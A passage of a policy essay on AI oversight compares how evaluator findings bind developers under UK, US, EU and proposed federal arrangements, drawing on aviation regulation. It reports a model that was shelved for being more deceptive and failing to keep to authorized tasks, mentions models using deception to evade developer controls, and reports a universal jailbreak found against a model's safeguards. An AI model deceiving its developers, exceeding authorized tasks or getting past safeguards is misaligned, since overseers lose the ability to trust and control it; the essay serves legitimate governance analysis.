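Kalkar and colleagues reply that approval should develop in stages. For now, the oversight body would check what it can already verify, including the evaluator's technical expertise, knowledge of the field where the AI is used, and quality control. A one-person firm might need only written procedures and a declaration of interests, not a compliance department. As researchers validate methods, approval would also require using them. The oversight body wouldn't evaluate AI systems itself and needn't be part of the government. Kalkar and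 colleagues cite ABET, a nonprofit that accredits American engineering degrees through expert review, published criteria and regular reassessment.

There is a good case for licensing evaluators now. They already sell their services, and it is useful to exclude those who lack relevant skills or have a large stake in the developer. Inspectors could also catch reports whose conclusions don't follow from their evidence, even if nobody had validated the underlying test.

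The weakness is that outsiders may not notice which stage they are in. The state may have checked only that an evaluator employs qualified people and keeps good records, but a hospital director who sees that a state-approved evaluator passed a tool will probably assume that the state knows the test works. California's agency must publish a statement that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system. Most people who read an evaluator's report won't see a disclaimer on a government website, so the approval itself should be called provisional.

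Loose early requirements could also become hard to tighten, because evaluators approved under them have a reason to lobby against stricter ones, especially if they would fail them. The 2025 version of SB 813 guarded against this by ending approval after three years and requiring the evaluator to reapply. The final law requires the agency to review its criteria regularly but sets no expiry date for designations. A short fixed term, perhaps two years while the methods are changing quickly, would force each evaluator to meet the newer requirements without anyone having to prove misconduct first.

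## How evaluators relate to regulators

An evaluator's authority depends on what somebody has to do after it reports a finding. That duty can be small, such as a minister having to reply in writing, or large, such as a developer having to keep a model off the market. A state can license an evaluator and inspect its work but still leave developers free to ignore everything it reports. UK AISI has plenty of influence without having authority over developers, who often fix the flaws it reports but are not required to.

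### One finding under four arrangements

In April 2026, UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. The institute estimated that the attack would take an expert 20 hours. OpenAI planned to sell the model to the public and rely on safeguards to block dangerous requests. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute's experts needed six hours to find a "universal jailbreak", a single method that gets past the safeguards on many kinds of request.

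UK AISI could only advise, so OpenAI decided what to do next. OpenAI changed the safeguards and said its external testing campaigns had confirmed that the final version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak they had verified. It released that version although UK AISI couldn't properly test it. The changes may well have worked, but OpenAI's statement was the only public evidence that they did.

If the institute had been a regulator that ran its own evaluations, the same staff could have demanded the final version and tried the jailbreak again. If the jailbreak still worked, they could have ordered OpenAI to fix it or restrict the model, and OpenAI could have challenged the order in court.

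In a third arrangement, a private evaluator finds the jailbreak and reports it to a regulator as well as to OpenAI. The regulator has the same powers as before but depends on the evaluator's testing. It needs enough expertise to tell a serious jailbreak from a trivial one, and if the evaluator is lenient, the regulator may never hear of the problem.

The last arrangement requires approval before release. To get it, OpenAI would have had to show the regulator, through a second test, that the final version resisted the attack.

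| Arrangement | Who decides on release | What happens if nobody tests the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser without powers | The developer | The model goes on sale |
| Regulator that evaluates for itself | The developer, unless the regulator steps in | The model goes on sale until the regulator acts |
| Private evaluator reporting to a regulator | The developer, unless the regulator steps in | The model goes on sale, and the regulator may not know |
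| Approval required before release | The regulator | The model stays off the market |

Delay therefore helps the developer in the first three arrangements and hurts it in the fourth. If developers finish 14 frontier models a year and an agency can assess only 10, an approval rule leaves four models waiting after one year and eight after two. Companies would press the agency to hurry, and some would have valid complaints. But if the requirement lapses whenever the agency is late, developers release four models a year without an assessment. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticized one proposal for compulsory testing because its requirement would bind developers only as far as CAISSI had the staff to keep up.

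### Advice and improvised power in the United States

CAISSI, like UK AISI, tests American models under voluntary agreements, and Transformer points out that neither federal officials nor the companies have any legal duty to listen to CAISSI. Yet the US government has stopped models from reaching customers. In June 2026 it used export controls against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and it also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. CAISSI played only a marginal role in either decision.

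In practice, American developers have sometimes needed approval, but no law defines who must apply, what they must prove or how long officials can take. Five Democratic senators complained about this "unpredictable approach" in a letter reported by Fortune (2026). Representative Lori Trahan called federal governance of AI "ad hoc, opaque and blunt" (Whitford, 2026, *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House*). An adviser's findings matter less here because officials can block a model without an adverse finding or allow its release despite one.

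The executive order of June 2 was supposed to create a more regular process. The NSA's director decides which models have enough cyber capability to count as "covered frontier models". The government then asks participating developers for access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order explicitly does not authorize compulsory licensing or approval, according to Tom's Hardware. It also gives CAISI no role. *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (Axios, 2026) cites one person who said officials had made the center take down its announcement of new testing agreements while they worked out the order.

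In late July, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic sent in edits to a draft of the voluntary testing framework that the order called for. The White House announced on August 3 that the framework was finished, but *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) noted that it did not disclose the tests or a starting date. Developers reviewed the framework at the White House on August 4, and *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that those present agreed to it. Only companies that might take part would see the details, according to another Fortune (2026) story. In September, advocacy groups asked President Trump to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

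Outsiders therefore can't tell what happens if the government's testers find something alarming. The 30-day limit suggests that not much does. Stein and colleagues expected an intensive test of a highly critical model to take a team about a month, which would leave no time to fix a flaw and test the repair. The good reasons for keeping the cyber tests secret don't apply to a rule about who must act on the results.

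### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a pact with President Trump on how to control their own frontier models. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers:

- controls on what models can do and how they behave, in training and in use
- an internal team that checks those controls
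- an outside auditor or evaluator that also checks them
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes problems

Under the accord, the outside evaluator assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", in the wording quoted by the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). An evaluator could therefore confirm that a weak control works as intended. The evaluator's report goes to the company's board, and the accord does not require adverse findings to reach a regulator. Reporting to the board is still better than reporting only to the manager of the team being criticized.

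Trump called the accord "morally binding". Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Two weeks earlier, a coalition had asked the Senate for much stronger oversight, with compulsory independent audits and standards set by the government. In its letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the coalition objected that voluntary commitments extend only as far as companies allow.

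In early December the companies agreed to deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists an internal team, an outside auditor and a plan for technical controls by December 31, and minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. Each company will also aim to hold a board committee meeting by the January date. The auditors will arrive up to a month before the standards they are supposed to check, and they have no deadline for finishing their work. They could use that time to criticize a draft of the standards, if the companies let them see one.

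A White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force oversees the accord. It adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for settling how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents, but that the task force did not discuss any new rules at its first meeting. Companies have to guess what the penalty for a delay would be, though the export controls of June give them some idea.

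### The EU AI Office's powers

The EU AI Office is the best example of a regulator that can evaluate for itself. The European Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on August 2, 2026, and it exercises them through the Office. They become more severe in steps:

1. The Office can demand documents and information from a developer.
2. If these are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model with its own staff or appoint outside experts to do so. The developer must give them access.
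3. The Commission can require the developer to comply with the law, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. It can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For a company with €50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is €1.5 billion. The same maximum applies to refusing evaluators access and to ignoring a recall. If the maximum for refusing access were lower, a developer with a dangerous model would find it cheaper to keep evaluators out and pay the smaller fine.

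In the best-known use of these powers so far, the Office took the first step and sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic when the documents they had volunteered reportedly fell short. Compulsory powers are meant for such cases, but requesting documents is much easier than evaluating a frontier model over its developer's objections.

If the EU AI Office had found the GPT-5.5 jailbreak, it could have insisted on testing the repaired version, which UK AISI had no power to do. But the EU AI Act doesn't require the Office's approval before a general-purpose model goes on the market, so OpenAI could have released the model while the Office was preparing its request. A later recall would achieve very little for a model with downloadable weights.

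### The federal proposals

Several proposals in Congress would write the improvised US arrangement into law, but none has passed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three most recent, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models.

They follow a discussion draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat. It would write CAISSI into law and have it license IVOs. The largest frontier developers would have to hire a licensed auditor, but Transformer notes that they wouldn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations. The draft would also override many state AI laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged it the best federal framework proposed up to that time but thought that, as written, it would do more harm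 than good because of the loss of state laws.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that it would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to Kalkar and colleagues, an IVO licensed through the Commerce Department would assess large developers every six months. Developers would report serious incidents to a new under secretary for AI security, and the government could suspend a model's development or deployment. Policy Gradients notes that the July version would override only new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models.

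Trahan's revised version no longer overrides stronger state laws. It still relies on IVOs, lets the government block a model, and sets no binding federal safety standards. The revision seems to have changed the balance between the federal government and the states more than the consequences of an adverse finding. It also weakened the bill's political support, because Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version, though Trahan says they are still talking.

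Without binding standards, an official who wants to block a model would have to argue from scratch that it is too dangerous. That flexibility allows officials to respond to a danger nobody foresaw, but it also makes it possible for the president's friends to win an exception.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and IVOs would do the testing. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. They would test models against government standards before the companies use them internally and before release. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people, and CAISSI could require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow.

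| Proposal | Who tests | What can follow an adverse finding | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | Licensed private auditors | The developer can ignore the recommendations | Overrides many of them |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Licensed private auditors | The government can suspend the model | Overrides new ones on certain subjects |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Licensed private auditors | The government can block the model | Keeps them |
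| MONITOR Act | Licensed private auditors | The government can refuse approval | Keeps them |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators | The Commerce Secretary can block the model | Keeps them |

The last three disagree mainly about who should test. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes IVOs, argued in a statement carried by Capitol Releases for a competitive market of verifiers accountable for real-world outcomes. The Institute for Security and Technology argues instead that government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry from nothing, because there are only about five frontier developers. OpenAI has pointed out that no private company can match the federal government's classified intelligence and weapons expertise. For the most dangerous capabilities, the case for government testers looks stronger, if Congress gives CAISSI a much larger budget.

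The SAFE AI Act's biggest weakness is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halts almost immediately, but Hashim and colleagues note that most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. If models' efficiency at planning AI experiments kept doubling every three months, as it has since late 2025, it would grow 64-fold in those 18 months. The Act is still a draft, and the first priority for amendment would be to give evaluators access sooner, since access doesn't depend on finished standards.

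A law can also leave the government with less power than it had. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill sets such a narrow threshold for blocking a release that it would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. The criticism is fair, though the government's present freedom to act comes partly from the lack of clear rules that the senators complained about.

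### The case for keeping evaluators apart from regulators

All these bills would bring evaluators closer to a body that can punish developers. Some people think this is a mistake. Their argument needs five premises:

1. Evaluators depend on information that developers hold, including problems that no outsider would think to ask about.
2. Developers share less of it with a body that can fine them or stop a release.
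3. A regulator can do both.
4. A separate evaluator without those powers would therefore learn more.
5. What it learned would prevent more harm than it could have prevented by giving orders.

The first and third premises are hard to dispute. The fifth often goes unstated, and it is false if developers tell the friendly evaluator everything and then ignore its advice.

The usual reply to the second premise is to make access compulsory. Biometric Update describes a 2025 bill that would require developers to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, and bar them from deploying a model unless they complied. The EU AI Act already gives the AI Office similar powers. An evaluator depends less on a developer's goodwill if the developer has to hand over its records.

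Legal powers to compel disclosure work best when an evaluator can name the information it needs. A regulator can demand the log of a training run, but it can't easily demand an engineer's hunch that the model behaves oddly. If engineers expect regulators to read their messages, they may stop writing such hunches down. Heavy fines for incomplete answers help regulators obtain documents but may make engineers more reluctant to record their hunches.

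An evaluator that can't punish developers isn't guaranteed good access either. UK AISI has no such power, and it still couldn't test GPT-5.5's final safeguards. An evaluator without powers may also work for a government that has them. The US government restricted Anthropic's models soon after CAISI apparently tested them. Even if the test had no influence, a developer that saw this could reasonably wonder whether to be so open next time. Separating evaluators from regulators encourages candor only if developers believe the evaluator won't simply pass on whatever they tell it.

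The Super Intelligence Force's planned incident-reporting system is poorly designed by this standard. It should give the government early warning of hacks, breaches and jailbreaks, but the official building it is Emil Michael, an under secretary in the department that declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic would have to report these incidents to a department it is opposing in court.

### Accident investigators and the Boeing 737 MAX

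American aviation has separated accident investigation from regulation for half a century. In the 1970s, Congress took the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, out of the Transportation Department, which includes the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA makes the rules, certifies aircraft and can ground them. The NTSB has none of these powers. It publishes the probable cause of each accident and makes recommendations, and the department must answer those addressed to it within 90 days. Courts can't admit the board's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

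However, the NTSB can subpoena witnesses and records, so it doesn't rely on goodwill. It is separate from the regulator and can also compel access, although people who make the argument about candor tend to treat these as alternatives.

Reports of near misses in aviation are better evidence for the second premise. In 1975 the FAA invited pilots to report their own mistakes and promised them some immunity. Pilots were wary of reporting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 NASA, which has no such power, began collecting the reports instead. NASA removes the names before sharing anything, and it has received roughly two million reports. The FAA evidently thought that people would tell NASA more, though nobody tested this in a controlled trial and the promise of immunity surely helped too.

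The Boeing 737 MAX case concerns a different part of the system, the certification of an aircraft before it carries passengers. The FAA had long delegated much of this work to Boeing employees, who approved parts of the design on its behalf. During development, Boeing made a flight-control program called MCAS much more powerful, and key FAA staff didn't know about the change. A fault in a single sensor could make the program push the plane's nose down. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

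Some of what happened fits the second premise well. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the FAA required pilots to train for the MAX in a simulator. In 2021 the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided on training, withholding information that could have led to this costly requirement.

The FAA didn't have enough of its own engineers looking directly at the design. Compulsory access to Boeing's information wasn't enough, because the FAA had handed so much of the work to Boeing that its own staff didn't know what to ask. The House Transportation Committee's 2020 investigation described a Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents who did delegated work said they had perceived undue pressure. A friendlier evaluator wouldn't have helped either, because somebody still had to decide whether the plane could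 fly, and Boeing would have had the same reason to mislead that person.

The regulator also failed to act decisively on a clear warning. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency reminded pilots how to respond and let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came less than five months after the first. If a separate body had made and published that estimate, the FAA would have had to defend its choice in public. In September 2019 the NTSB criticized the assumptions about pilots' reactions that Boeing had used and the FAA had accepted, a criticism that an investigator inside the FAA would have found much more awkward to write.

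The aviation example therefore supports separating evaluators from regulators after an accident, but not before a product goes on sale. For AI, this would mean an independent investigator with subpoena power for incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face. An AI version of the NTSB could have demanded the infrastructure data that METR and Redwood Research couldn't inspect. A confidential reporting system like NASA's could collect engineers' concerns. But tests before release belong with or close to the regulator that has to act on them. The greater danger at that stage is that the regulator leaves the tests to the developer and keeps too few experts to question them, as the FAA did.

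The comparison with the NTSB has a limit. Aircraft crashes are rare and conspicuous, so the NTSB knows when to start an investigation. A model could deceive its developer without causing a visible accident, and an investigator that waits for one would miss the deception.

### Who would have decided on GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported, citing The Wall Street Journal. The Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorized tasks.

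OpenAI's own staff found the problem, and OpenAI itself decided to give up a product launch in a very competitive market. People who favor self-regulation can fairly cite this as a success, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because a developer can decline to release its own model under any law. Self-regulation and government regulation could have led to different outcomes only if OpenAI had seen the same results and still wanted to release the model.

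With only advisers, OpenAI would have gone ahead. UK AISI might have objected, if it had received the model in time and found the same fault. The accord's board committee might have stopped the release, but OpenAI would still have been deciding about OpenAI. (The president could have reached for export controls again, perhaps without knowing about the test results.)

The EU AI Office could have demanded the results, tested the model and restricted it in Europe. It would probably have acted after the release, since developers don't need its permission to release a model. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would already have been on site, and the Commerce Secretary could have blocked the model before anyone outside used it.

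The FRONTIER Act would have left the decision with the Commerce Department, on the advice of a private evaluator that visits every six months. A model that OpenAI finished in August and planned to sell in October could fall between two visits. Even if the evaluator had caught the model's deception, the department would have had no binding standard for how much deception is acceptable. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the June draft, unlike the state laws the paper compares, didn't count a model's use of deception to evade its developer's controls as a "critical safety incident", so OpenAI might not have had to report the behavior as one.

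Under the MONITOR Act, OpenAI would have needed approval, and an honest application would have included the failed tests. If a bad internal result can get an application rejected, a developer has a reason to test less thoroughly, or to stop when the results look good. This incentive worries people who want evaluators kept separate. To avoid penalizing OpenAI for the thorough testing that exposed GPT-6.1 Astra's faults, the law would have to specify which tests to run and let outsiders repeat some of them.

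Shelving a release also doesn't stop a company from using the model internally, where a deceptive model can do harm even if it has no customers. Of the three newest proposals, Hashim and colleagues describe only the SAFE AI Act as requiring tests before internal use. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and no federal law required anyone outside the company to confirm that it had fixed the problem.
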